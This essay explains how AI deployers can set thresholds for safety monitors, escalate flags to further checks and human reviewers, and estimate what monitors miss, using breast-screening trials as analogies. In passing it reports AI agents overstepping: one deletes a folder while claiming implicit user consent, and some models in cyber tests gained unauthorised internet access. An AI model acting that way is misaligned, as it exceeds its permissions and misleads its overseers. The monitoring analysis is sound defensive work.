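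Anthropic has since narrowed the margin. In August, it rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. So the company now considers most of the earlier switches unnecessary. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding tool. Part of that drop came from a decision to let the model look for vulnerabilities, not from a better classifier. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, another recent model.

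### Who should set the costs

*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* counts medical, psychological and social harms, financial costs and lost opportunities. People weigh these differently. In medicine, the patient usually bears the harm of both treatment and going without it, so the patient's own values can set the cut-off. In Djulbegovic and colleagues' model, a patient who minds the side effects twice as much as another has a cut-off twice as high.

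Chatbot users can set the threshold themselves when false alarms and missed warnings affect only them. For example, a nurse might want a warning whenever an answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a student might want one only at 20%. But someone asking for help with a cyberattack shouldn't set the threshold for blocking it, because the victims would be other people.

The deployer isn't neutral either, because it pays for reviewers and takes the blame for a scandal, while users bear most of the inconvenience of false flags. Competition only partly corrects this bias. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions.

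Users can't object to a restriction they don't know about. Anthropic at first hid a safeguard that limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models. After researchers objected, the company made it visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff".

A deployer should publish the cut-off for each action in terms that people can dispute, such as "we accept up to 50 unnecessary warnings for one useful one". It should consult both the people who are wrongly flagged and those the harm would affect. Governments have a stronger claim to set the cut-off for catastrophic risks because these fall on the public, but they should publish their reasoning too.

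The deployer can also check whether a disagreement changes the decision. In the invented service, suppose some people think an unnecessary warning does 1 unit of harm and others think it does 5. Their cut-offs are 2% and 9%, but both justify warnings for the high and medium groups but not the low one. They would need to settle the disagreement only if someone put the harm noticeably higher. At 10 units, for example, the cut-off would be 17%, and only the 600 conversations with the highest scores would justify a warning.

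## Escalating flagged cases to further checks and human reviewers

A flag from the hypothetical monitor is right 4.3% of the time. That is enough to justify a warning, but a suspension requires about a 29% probability that the flag is right. Escalation, which means sending a flagged item to a slower, more expensive or more authoritative check, can provide the additional evidence needed to reach that level.

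Suppose a stronger language model reads all 20,880 flagged conversations and escalates 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. That leaves 810 harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones, a positive predictive value of 45%. The second check has a likelihood ratio of 90% divided by 5%, or 18, so it multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by 18, from 900 to 19,980 to 810 to 999. With the harms and benefits assumed earlier, suspending these accounts would do 40,500 units of good and 19,980 of harm, although more than half of the suspensions would be mistakes.

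The second check also drops 90 harmful conversations that the monitor had caught, so overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%. Every further stage lowers sensitivity again, because it can drop harmful cases but can't recover those closed earlier. If a human reviewer then confirms 90% of the remaining harmful cases and 10% of the harmless ones, 729 harmful and about 100 harmless cases remain. The positive predictive value is now 88%, but the service acts on only 73% of the harmful conversations.

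A deployer can recover some of that loss by lowering the first threshold. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage system in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends those it flags to a more accurate one that needs more compute. A first-stage flag doesn't itself lead to a refusal, so the system can tolerate more false positives at that stage. Suppose the deployer lowers the invented monitor's threshold until it catches 95% of harmful conversations and flags 5% of harmless ones. After the second check, reviewers would get 855 harmful cases and about 2,500 harmless ones, an increase of 45 harmful and about 1,500 harmless cases.

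Staging also saves computing power. If the second check uses 50 times as much as the first, running it only on the original 2.1% of traffic roughly doubles the total used for monitoring, while running it on all traffic would multiply the total by about 50.

Anthropic has measured this trade-off in a two-stage check on the actions of its coding agent. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of actions in real traffic and missed 6.6% of the actions in which the agent overstepped. The two stages together wrongly flagged only 0.4% but missed 17%. So the second stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms and kept about 89% of the real problems the first stage had caught, close to the invented figures. The test had only 52 real examples of overstepping, so the true miss rate for the two stages together could be from about 9% to 30%.

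### When both checks make the same mistakes

The 45% figure holds only if the second check is as accurate on flagged conversations as on others. It may be much less accurate, because the monitor flags the harmless conversations that look most like harmful ones. Both checks may misjudge a nurse's question about overdoses or a chapter of a crime novel for the same reason.

If the second check sent reviewers 40% of the harmless conversations flagged by the monitor instead of 5%, they would get 7,992 harmless cases along with the 810 harmful ones, and the positive predictive value would be 9%. A test on ordinary traffic could miss this problem, because the second check's false-positive rate on all harmless conversations would still be 5% if it flagged 4.3% of the harmless conversations that the monitor had not flagged.

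The deployer therefore has to test the second check on conversations that the first one flagged. A random sample of 1,000 flags would contain about 957 harmless conversations, more than enough to tell whether the second check wrongly flags 5% of them or 40%. The remaining 43 or so harmful conversations would give only a rough estimate of how many the second check wrongly drops.

Shared misses matter less when both checks must flag a case. A conversation that the monitor misses never reaches the second check, so it makes no difference whether the second check would have missed it too. Shared misses do matter if the deployer runs both checks on all traffic and escalates whatever either one flags:

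| Rule for escalating | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags it | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| Both flag it, independent errors | 810 | 999 | 45% |
| Both flag it, many shared false alarms | 810 | 7,992 | 9% |
| Either flags it, independent errors | 990 | 68,931 | 1.4% |

The last rule misses only 10 harmful conversations if the two checks err independently. If both checks missed exactly the same conversations, it would miss 100, and the second check would add only false alarms.

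Breast screening provides evidence that a program and human reviewers can miss the same cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a program that scores mammograms (breast X-rays) from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a negative screen and the next one. If the program's errors were unrelated to the radiologists', the two shares would be about equal. The newer version raised the first share to 93.5%, but the second was 44.5%, so the upgrade helped mostly with cancers that radiologists already found.

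Some interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) grow after the last X-ray or don't show up on it, so no reader of that image could find them, however skilled. Similarly, a second check that uses the same transcript as the first can't detect problems the transcript doesn't show.

### Choosing a check that uses different evidence

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can reveal tumours that a mammogram doesn't show, but it is too expensive to offer to everyone. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports a Swedish trial that used an AI score to select women for MRI. Women were eligible if radiologists had cleared their mammogram but the AI had scored it in the top 6.9%. The researchers randomly assigned participants to have an MRI scan or not. The scans found 64 cancers per 1,000 examinations, almost four times the rate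 in an earlier trial that had selected women by breast density.

For a chatbot, the equivalent of the MRI scan is information from outside the flagged conversation, such as the account's history, the kind of customer, the files an agent changed or the user's answer to a question.

Sometimes the information needed to settle a flag is easy to look up, such as who wrote the transcript. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review in which a model flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people hired to test its safeguards, so knowing who wrote them settled about 95% of the flags. A closer reading might not have done so, because a tester's request can look just like a real one. Staff read the remaining 62 transcripts and 30 others and found no clearly concerning misuse.

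Removing information can also help. In its check on coding agents, Anthropic hides the agent's own comments from the classifier. An agent that deletes a folder, for example, may write that the user had implicitly agreed to it, and a classifier that reads this explanation is likely to repeat the agent's mistake. With the comments hidden, the classifier sees only the user's request and the deletion, and has to work out whether the request covered it.

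### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain of checks on the AI agents that OpenAI uses internally. The chain starts with probes of the model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Its purpose is to let people intervene before an incident gets worse.

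Probes suit the first layer because they need very little extra compute. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* explains that they read activity the model has already computed, and it summarizes research which found that combining probes with text classifiers can greatly reduce compute and also reduce errors. An investigative agent needs far more compute per case, but it can look for evidence outside the flagged passage, such as whether someone had approved the action.

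In a test on recorded incidents, OpenAI's system detected between 79.6% and 91.4% of them, depending on the urgency level. OpenAI already knew about these incidents, so the test, like METR's collection, leaves out misbehaviour that nobody noticed. OpenAI also audits its current traffic, including a random sample of unflagged activity, which can reveal other kinds of problems.

These percentages are sensitivities, so they don't measure how many alerts are false. They also don't apply to activity that never enters the system. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Covering more activity can matter more than adding another layer. If each of four layers passes 95% of real incidents to the next stage, the chain catches 81% of the incidents that enter it, but if it covers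 only half of all activity, it catches about 41% overall.

### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's newest check on users, in which the same model answers a request and then judges the conversation. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude responds with a brief assessment. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. A Chinese news report on the method, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the added computation at less than 2%, compared with almost a quarter for some separate safety models that have to reread the whole conversation.

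At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier, a model working from written instructions, flags as potentially harmful. It flags 94% of the high-priority ones.

These rates measure agreement with another model. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and all its flags are correct. If self-assessment catches 78% of those and none that the classifier missed, it catches only 62% of all harmful conversations. Some of its "false positives" could also be harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed. Even if the classifier were always right, a 1% false-positive rate in the invented service would produce 9,990 false flags and 780 correct ones, so only about 7% of flags would be correct.

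Training may have made the two models' errors more alike. According to 凤凰网, Claude learned to write assessments from examples by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and later earned rewards partly for giving priority scores similar to that model's. If the stronger model mistakes security research for an attack, Claude may learn to do so too, and sending the case to the stronger model for a second opinion would confirm the error.

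But Claude also seems to have learned something more general than its teacher's examples. When Anthropic left cyberattacks or financial fraud out of the training data, detection of the missing category hardly fell. The small open model that Yang and colleagues trained on insecure code did much worse on other kinds of misbehaviour. Model size probably explains some of the difference, because when Anthropic tested four sizes of model, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%.

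O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that Claude's self-assessment isn't independent of its answer. A small moderation model understands less, but whatever persuaded Claude to help with a harmful request hasn't persuaded the moderation model. O'Shei expects companies to use both kinds of check. That seems right, because self-assessment can share the mistakes in Claude's answers without sharing the older classifiers' mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods didn't identify. They don't measure how often self-assessment and the classifiers miss the same conversations, which a deployer would need to know to calculate how much the two catch together.

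Anthropic uses the assessments to find patterns across conversations as well as problems in single ones. Each night, the system groups flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to safety staff. 凤凰网 reports that one review found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, which Anthropic reported to the US centre for missing and exploited children.

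Repeated flags are strong evidence only if an innocent account would rarely get them. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations and its errors are independent, someone who has 100 harmless conversations a day would get five or more false flags on about one day in 300. A crime novelist might get five every day because the same subject matter keeps triggering the monitor. A company with 10,000 harmless conversations a day would get about 100 false flags daily. The system should therefore compare each account's flags with the number expected for its volume and type of work.

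### One or two radiologists for each mammogram

The best evidence on staged review comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial. Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that a shortage of specialists makes this hard to sustain. MASAI randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to this double reading or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms that the software scored from 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, all with the software's help.

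*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the number of readings by 44%. False positives didn't rise significantly. The reduction in readings is about what we would expect if a tenth of mammograms scored 10, since each mammogram would then need 1.1 readings on average instead of two.

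Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some would never have caused illness. Most of the extra cancers found in MASAI were small but invasive, which suggests that finding them was useful. Interval cancers are a better test, since they include those that screening missed. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading was appreciably worse on this measure, and found that it was not. The trial provides only weak evidence that interval cancers became rarer.

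The MASAI trial can't separate the effect of choosing which mammograms get a second reader from the effect of showing radiologists the software's findings. A radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores, whereas most chatbot deployers' staff never see an unflagged conversation. The trial therefore supports using scores to decide how much human attention each case gets, but it didn't test leaving low-scoring cases to the software alone.

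### Why diagnosis comes before treatment

Before operating on a woman with a suspicious mammogram, doctors take more images and, if those are also suspicious, a tissue sample. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women in the MASAI trial, 2.2% of those in the AI group were called back and 6.1 per 1,000 were found to have cancer. So only about 28% of the women called back had cancer, and treating them all without further tests would have meant treating roughly 18 healthy women for every seven with cancer.

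The extra tests work because they use different evidence. A biopsy examines cells, so it can clear a harmless shadow that two radiologists found suspicious. The tests also do some harm. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* lists anxiety, uncertainty and unnecessary invasive procedures among the effects of false positives. Doctors accept these harms when they recall a patient because an untreated cancer is worse, but they would not risk an unnecessary operation on the same evidence.

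A deployer can separate screening from diagnosis in the same way. The monitor's flag would open an investigation, and the deployer would take serious action only on the basis of its result. The deployer can act without investigating first when the action is mild, such as a warning, or when waiting would be more dangerous than a mistake. For example, if an agent seems to be deleting a customer's database, the deployer should stop it first and then find out whether the customer asked for the deletion.

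### How human reviewers go wrong

Human reviewers are usually the last stage, but they also miss some harmful cases and flag some harmless ones. They can miss a larger share of harmful cases when those cases are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Trained staff may do better, but this effect is another reason to filter cases before people review them. In the invented service, one flagged case in 23 is harmful before the second check, and almost one in two after it.

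Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings because so many have been false. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug-safety alerts on their computers. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that each extra reminder during a visit made American primary care doctors about 30% less likely to accept one.

A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are fatigued. A perfect reviewer would dismiss the 96% of the invented monitor's original flags that are false, but only 55% of the cases that pass the second check. If staff dismissed 90% of those 1,809 cases, they would uphold about 181 and dismiss at least 629 of the 810 harmful conversations. So the deployer should compare the override rate with the share of flags known to be false, and then check whether reviewers are dismissing the right ones. In 2014, Karen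 Nanji and colleagues examined overrides of drug alerts in outpatient clinics. Doctors overrode about 53% of the alerts, and only about half of those overrides were appropriate.

Reviewers can also trust a monitor too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 45%.

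If reviewers mostly agree with the monitor because they have seen its score, their agreement adds little evidence. Suppose a reviewer who sees the score confirms 95% of harmful cases and 60% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If 45% of the cases that reach her after the second check are harmful, only about 56% of those she confirms will be harmful. That share would be about 87% for a reviewer who confirms 85% of harmful cases and 10% of harmless ones without seeing the score.

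If the score is hidden, reviewers may miss something that the monitor detected. Breast-screening researchers have tried both showing and hiding the AI result. Radiologists in the Swedish study MASAI had the software's help. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a mammogram with a high enough AI score then went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This procedure keeps the three judgements separate and still uses the AI's finding.

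A deployer can do something similar with one reviewer. She reads the conversation, records a verdict, and only then sees the score and the monitor's reasons. She may change her verdict, but the system keeps both. If she usually changes her verdict to match the monitor's and audits show that this makes her less accurate, the deployer should stop showing her the score.

Careful reviewers still disagree. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If two reviewers make independent errors and each is right 85% of the time, they will agree on about 74% of cases, so reviewers who agree this often may still make a fair number of mistakes. For serious cases, two people should judge separately and a third should settle disagreements, as some breast-screening programmes do. In the invented service, reading all 1,809 escalated cases twice takes 3,618 readings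 a month, which is within the team's capacity of 5,000. Reading all 20,880 original flags twice would take more than eight times that capacity.

### What an escalated case should contain

Claude's self-assessments are a good starting point for a case file. Zhang and colleagues list five items: whether the request may be harmful, the type of harm, a score for how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence reason for the assessment. Recording refusals matters because a harmful request that Claude refused may need a different response from one it fulfilled.

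A reviewer needs more than this to reach an independent verdict:

- The flagged passage with enough of the conversation before and after it to show what the user meant, and a record of any actions an agent took.
- The rule that the conversation may have broken, with examples of what the rule allows.
- Relevant facts from outside the conversation, such as the type of customer, earlier flags on the account and how reviewers settled them.
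- The likeliest innocent explanation, and what evidence would confirm it.
- Which checks flagged the case, their versions, and how often cases with the same combination of flags turn out to be harmful.
- Any measure already in force, and the deadline for a decision.

The file should show the reviewer the conversation and the rule before the monitor's explanation. The explanation can save time, but a sentence such as "user is planning fraud" will bias how the reviewer reads everything after it. The file should also give the outcomes of the user's earlier flags. If reviewers cleared all of them, that suggests the user's ordinary work sets off the monitor, whereas the number of flags alone would make an innocent user look worse.

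The rate of harm given in a reviewer's case file should come from cases flagged by the same checks. A reviewer who sees that the monitor has a likelihood ratio of 45 and the second check one of 18 may multiply them and conclude that the case is almost certainly harmful. With a base rate of 0.1%, the probability of harm is 45% if the two checks err independently, and 9% if they share many false alarms.

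### Time limits and interim measures

The time limit should depend on how much harm could happen while a case waits. Anthropic's nightly grouping of flags suits a fraud operation that runs for weeks, but would be far too slow for a user who says she has taken an overdose. For an agent about to delete files, even a few minutes may be too long, so the system has to hold the action until someone decides.

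Limits are only useful if there are enough staff to meet them. The invented service escalates about 60 cases a day. If its reviewers can close 50, the backlog will grow to about 300 in a month, and a new case will then wait six days. Reading urgent cases first keeps their wait short but makes the others wait longer. The deployer then needs more reviewers or a higher threshold for routine cases, though a higher threshold will miss more harm.

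Meanwhile, the deployer can take a measure that is easy to undo. For example, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, if a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply. The user keeps the account, and an innocent request may still get a useful answer. The deployer can also pause one risky function, such as sending bulk email, and leave the rest of the service available.

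Interim measures need an end date, because a slow review can turn a short pause into a punishment. If the invented service restricted every escalated account for two days, users in the 999 harmless cases each month would lose about 2,000 days of normal service. An expired restriction should lift automatically unless a named person renews it and records a reason. Where an error could be catastrophic or irreversible, the agent's action should instead stay blocked by default, and the case should move to someone more senior.

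### Who may close a case

An automated check also closes every case it doesn't pass on. The second check in the invented service closes 19,071 flagged conversations a month, and 90 of them are harmful. That is one in 212, almost five times the rate in all traffic. No staff could read that many conversations, so closing most of them automatically is reasonable, but reviewers should regularly read a random sample of the closed ones. A deployer may also let only a person close flags for the most serious kinds of harm, such as a planned attack or a child in danger.

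One trained reviewer can close a routine case as harmless. A high-priority case should be closed only if two reviewers independently judge it harmless, because nobody may look at the conversation again after a mistake. If they can't agree, or the rule doesn't cover the case, it should go to a specialist in that kind of harm. If reviewers run out of time, they should record the case as "unresolved" rather than "harmless". The deployer may later use their verdicts to measure or retrain the monitor, and a false "harmless" label would train it to miss similar cases.

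Someone outside the product team should make the final decision on flags that could delay a launch. Reviewers should still ask the team, who often know best why an agent behaved as it did. The same applies to a large customer's account manager, who may know that the flagged conversations come from a fraud-prevention team but also has an incentive to accept a harmless explanation.

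## Dividing a limited review budget between flagged and unflagged cases

These escalation checks begin only after the hypothetical monitor flags a conversation, so they can't find the 100 harmful conversations it misses each month. Reviewers can find those only by reading unflagged conversations, which leaves less time for flagged ones, where harm is far more common.

A deployer reviews conversations to find harmful ones it can act on and to learn how many the monitor misses. Suppose it has 2,000 human reviews a month to divide, and flags go straight from the monitor to the reviewers. If the reviewers read 2,000 randomly chosen flagged conversations, they will find about 86 harmful ones, compared with an average of 0.2, or one every five months, if they read 2,000 randomly chosen unflagged ones.

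A deployer who only wants to find harm should therefore read flags, starting with the highest scores. In the score groups used earlier to set thresholds, the 600 high-scoring flags and 1,400 of the medium-scoring ones would contain about 431 harmful conversations. Control-evaluation research likewise compares monitors by what they catch within a fixed number of reviews.

Reviewing only flagged cases can hide a growing problem. If scammers switch to a style that the monitor doesn't recognise, reviewers will find fewer scams and the service will look safer.

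### Verification bias

Doctors usually do a biopsy only if an earlier test looked suspicious. This causes verification bias, which arises when a test's result affects whether anyone checks if it was right. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only positive results makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. If nobody checks any negative results, every known case is one that the test caught, so the test's measured sensitivity is 100% whatever the true figure.

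Anthropic used a model to search its contractors' chats, and The Next Web describes 62 flags that remained unexplained. Reading the flagged transcripts could show whether the model was right to flag them, but not how many harmful transcripts it missed.

If people have checked at least some negative results, a method that Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983 can correct the bias. It assumes that the checked items in each group are typical of that group:

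estimated harmful items in a group = size of the group × share of its checked items that are harmful

corrected sensitivity = estimated harmful flagged items / estimated harmful items in both groups.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those 75 have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those 40 have cancer. Counting only the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. If the same rates held for the patients without biopsies, there would be about 67 cancers among the 100 abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 normal ones. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 67 out of 117, or 57%.

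Weighting by inverse sampling probability gives the same answer and works even when every item has a different chance of review. Each checked item gets a weight of one divided by its probability of being checked. A patient with an abnormal scan had a 75% chance of a biopsy and counts as 1.33 patients, while one with a normal scan had a 10% chance and counts as 10. The five cancers that the scan missed therefore count as 50.

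Both methods require that only the test result, or whatever else the deployer used to set the probabilities, affected which cases were checked. If reviewers open unflagged conversations because a user complained, those conversations will contain more harm than usual, and weighting them as a random sample will greatly exaggerate how much the monitor misses. A deployer with several monitors also needs to account for which of them flagged each item. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the Begg-Greenes method to three screening tests. With three monitors, the deployer needs reviews from each of the eight combinations of flags, including the huge group that no monitor flagged.

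When reviewers find few missed cases, one more or one fewer can change the corrected sensitivity a lot. In the scan example, it would be 77% if the 40 biopsies found two missed cancers, 87% if they found one and 100% if they found none. Cronin and Vickers also describe a real study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but finding one missed case would have reduced that to 70%.

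Checking more cases doesn't help if the checks skip almost all the low-scoring ones. In simulations with 5,000 patients, Cronin and Vickers tried to recover a known AUROC of 0.75. When 60% of patients were checked, but almost none of those with low test results, the estimates ranged from 0.55 to 0.82. The range narrowed to 0.68 to 0.82 when only 10% were checked but more of them had low results.

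### Neyman allocation

The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out in 1934 how to divide a sample between groups to estimate a total as precisely as possible. Here the total is the number of harmful conversations in a month. Count each harmful conversation as 1 and each harmless one as 0. If a share *p* of a group is harmful, the standard deviation within the group is

*S* = √(*p* × (1 − *p*)).

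If a group has *N* conversations and a standard deviation of *S*, and reviewers read *n* of the conversations at random, the estimated number of harmful ones has a variance of about *N*²*S*²/*n*. One more review reduces this variance by about *N*²*S*²/*n*². If an extra review helped more in one group than in the other, moving a review there would improve the overall estimate. At the best split, an extra review therefore helps equally in both groups, so *N* × *S*/*n* is the same for both. Each group's number of reviews should therefore be proportional to *N* × *S*.

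| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations (*N*) | 20,880 | 979,120 |
| Share harmful (*p*) | 4.3% | 0.010% |
| Standard deviation (*S*) | 0.203 | 0.0101 |
| *N* × *S* | 4,240 | 9,895 |
| Share of reviews | 30% | 70% |
| Reviews out of 2,000 | 600 | 1,400 |

Unflagged conversations vary much less than flagged ones, but there are 47 times as many of them, so they get most of the reviews. With this split, the estimated number of harmful conversations would have a standard error of about 320, compared with about 710 for 2,000 conversations drawn at random from all traffic.

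The exact split matters little. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) gives a formula for how much a different split raises the variance. For each group, it divides the square of the best share by the actual share, then adds the results. If the best split is 30% flagged and 70% unflagged, an even split gives 0.3²/0.5 + 0.7²/0.5 = 1.16, so the variance is 16% higher than at the best split. But if flagged conversations got 90% of the reviews, the variance would be five times as high.

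### Where the formula fails

Even with the best split, the deployer learns very little about what the monitor misses. The 1,400 unflagged reviews would contain 0.14 harmful conversations on average, so there is an 87% chance that reviewers would find none and the deployer would estimate that the monitor missed nothing. If reviewers found one, the estimate would be about 700, seven times too high. The estimates are right on average, but no single month's estimate can be close to the true number of 100.

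Neyman's formula also requires the rates of harm that the reviews are supposed to measure. If the deployer estimates these rates from last month's results, and reviewers found no harm among the unflagged conversations, the estimated standard deviation there is zero. The formula then allocates every review to flagged conversations, and the deployer stops looking for missed harm because one small sample contained none.

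If reviewers read *n* randomly chosen conversations and find no harm, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share that is harmful is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a share *q* of conversations is harmful, the chance of finding no harm in *n* of them is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*qn*) when *q* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *qn* is about 3.

After 1,400 clean reviews, the upper limit on the share of unflagged conversations that are missed cases is 3/1,400, or 0.21%. The 979,120 unflagged conversations could therefore include up to about 2,100 missed cases. If the monitor caught 900 cases, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

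To show that the monitor missed at most 100 harmful conversations a month, reviewers would have to read about 29,000 unflagged conversations without finding any harm. That would take up all of the deployer's 2,000 monthly reviews for more than a year, and reviewers would probably find at least one harmful conversation. If the monitor misses 100 a month, a sample of that size would contain three on average, with only a one in 20 chance of containing none. A clean sample would be likely only if the true number were much lower. If it were 10, the chance would be about 74%.

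### Sampling by score band

One remedy is to divide the unflagged conversations by score. Suppose 80 of the 100 missed cases are among the 20,000 conversations that scored just below the threshold. Reading 1,000 of those would find about four missed cases, compared with 0.1 in 1,000 random unflagged conversations. Under Neyman's formula, about 860 reviews would now go to flagged conversations, 250 to the band just below the threshold and 890 to the rest. The standard error of the estimated total would fall from about 320 to 220.

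Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, recommend sampling of this kind for social media. The Digital Services Act, a European Union law, requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation, but doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues argue that platforms should report precision and recall (positive predictive value and sensitivity), because they could otherwise choose whichever measure makes them look best. Recall is harder to measure because violations are rare. Some platforms already publish how common violations are, and Wei and colleagues point out that a platform's recall can be calculated by dividing the number of violations it acted on by the total number this figure implies.

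In simulations, Wei and colleagues found that estimating recall took far fewer reviews when cases were sampled by classifier score than when they were sampled purely at random. If reviewers draw cases at random within each score band and weight each band's results by its size, inaccurate scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

A deployer can also use scores to split the budget before any reviews are done. If the scores are calibrated, the labels of conversations with score *s* have a variance of *s* × (1 − *s*), so labels vary most at scores near 50% and least near 0 or 100%. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) reports a test of this approach on question-answering systems, with 250 human labels for each. For one system, people's labels didn't vary in the five lowest score bands, so moving labels out of those bands made the estimate more precise. For another,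 people gave a positive label to only 77% of the answers in the top band. A deployer who treated high scores there as near-certain would review too few cases in that band.

For safety monitors, the greater danger is in the lowest score band. After 890 clean reviews in that band, the rule of three still allows for up to about 3,200 missed cases there, which is more than the limit of 2,100 for all unflagged conversations after 1,400 reviews. Dividing reviews by score band makes the estimate more precise if the scores are informative, but it helps least with harm that the monitor confidently scores as safe.

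The groups can also come from information other than the monitor's output. *Efficient Estimation and Evaluation of Prediction Rules in Semi-Supervised Settings* (2020) notes that in research on health records, medical experts can often define a simple filter for a large group in which a disease is more common. A chatbot deployer might group conversations by customer type, or by whether the account is linked to earlier fraud. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) also considers clustering, which groups items by similarity. Reviewing a few conversations from every cluster covers unusual subjects that a simple random sample might miss.

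### A cheaper reviewer for a large random sample

The deployer can check many more conversations by having a language model read a large random sample of unflagged traffic and pass suspicious conversations to people. OpenAI does something similar with the AI agents it uses internally. It sends the later checks a random 5% of the activity that its first layer did not flag.

If the invented service did this, an automated reviewer would read about 49,000 unflagged conversations a month, of which five would be harmful. Suppose it passes 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones on to people. They would then read about 494 conversations and find four or five harmful ones. Each harmful conversation they find represents 20 because the sample is 5% of the traffic. Dividing by 90% accounts for those the automated reviewer missed, so finding 4.5 would imply 100 unflagged harmful conversations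 in total.

One month's result would still be rough, but over three months reviewers might find 13 cases. That would put the number missed between about 50 and 165 a month, and the monitor's sensitivity between about 85% and 95%. This sensitivity range is much narrower than the 30% to 100% after 1,400 clean human reviews, and getting it takes only about 500 human reviews a month. Because people check everything the automated reviewer picks out, its false-positive rate can't distort the estimate the way it can in the Rogan-Gladen correction.

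The 90% figure may be too high, because these conversations have already got past one monitor and may get past the automated reviewer too. If the reviewer catches only 45%, the same 4.5 finds imply 200 missed cases. Doctors face a similar problem when they check positive and negative results in different ways. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a lung scan for blood clots, in which 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had an X-ray of their blood vessels, the most trusted test. For the other 74, researchers relied on a weaker check, whether signs of a clot appeared later. Checking negative results less thoroughly than positive ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. So the deployer should test the automated reviewer on harmful conversations that the monitor is known to have missed, not on ones it caught.

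For the rarest problems, automated reviewers may have to read everything. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's search for cybersecurity tests in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet. The search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, so a random sample of 29,000 would almost certainly have contained none. One of the four happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Applying a second method to all traffic can also improve the first. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude's self-assessments have helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

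### Reports from outside

Complaints from users, questions from the police and warnings from outside researchers can reveal harm that the monitor missed. Breast-screening programmes similarly learn about missed cases from interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

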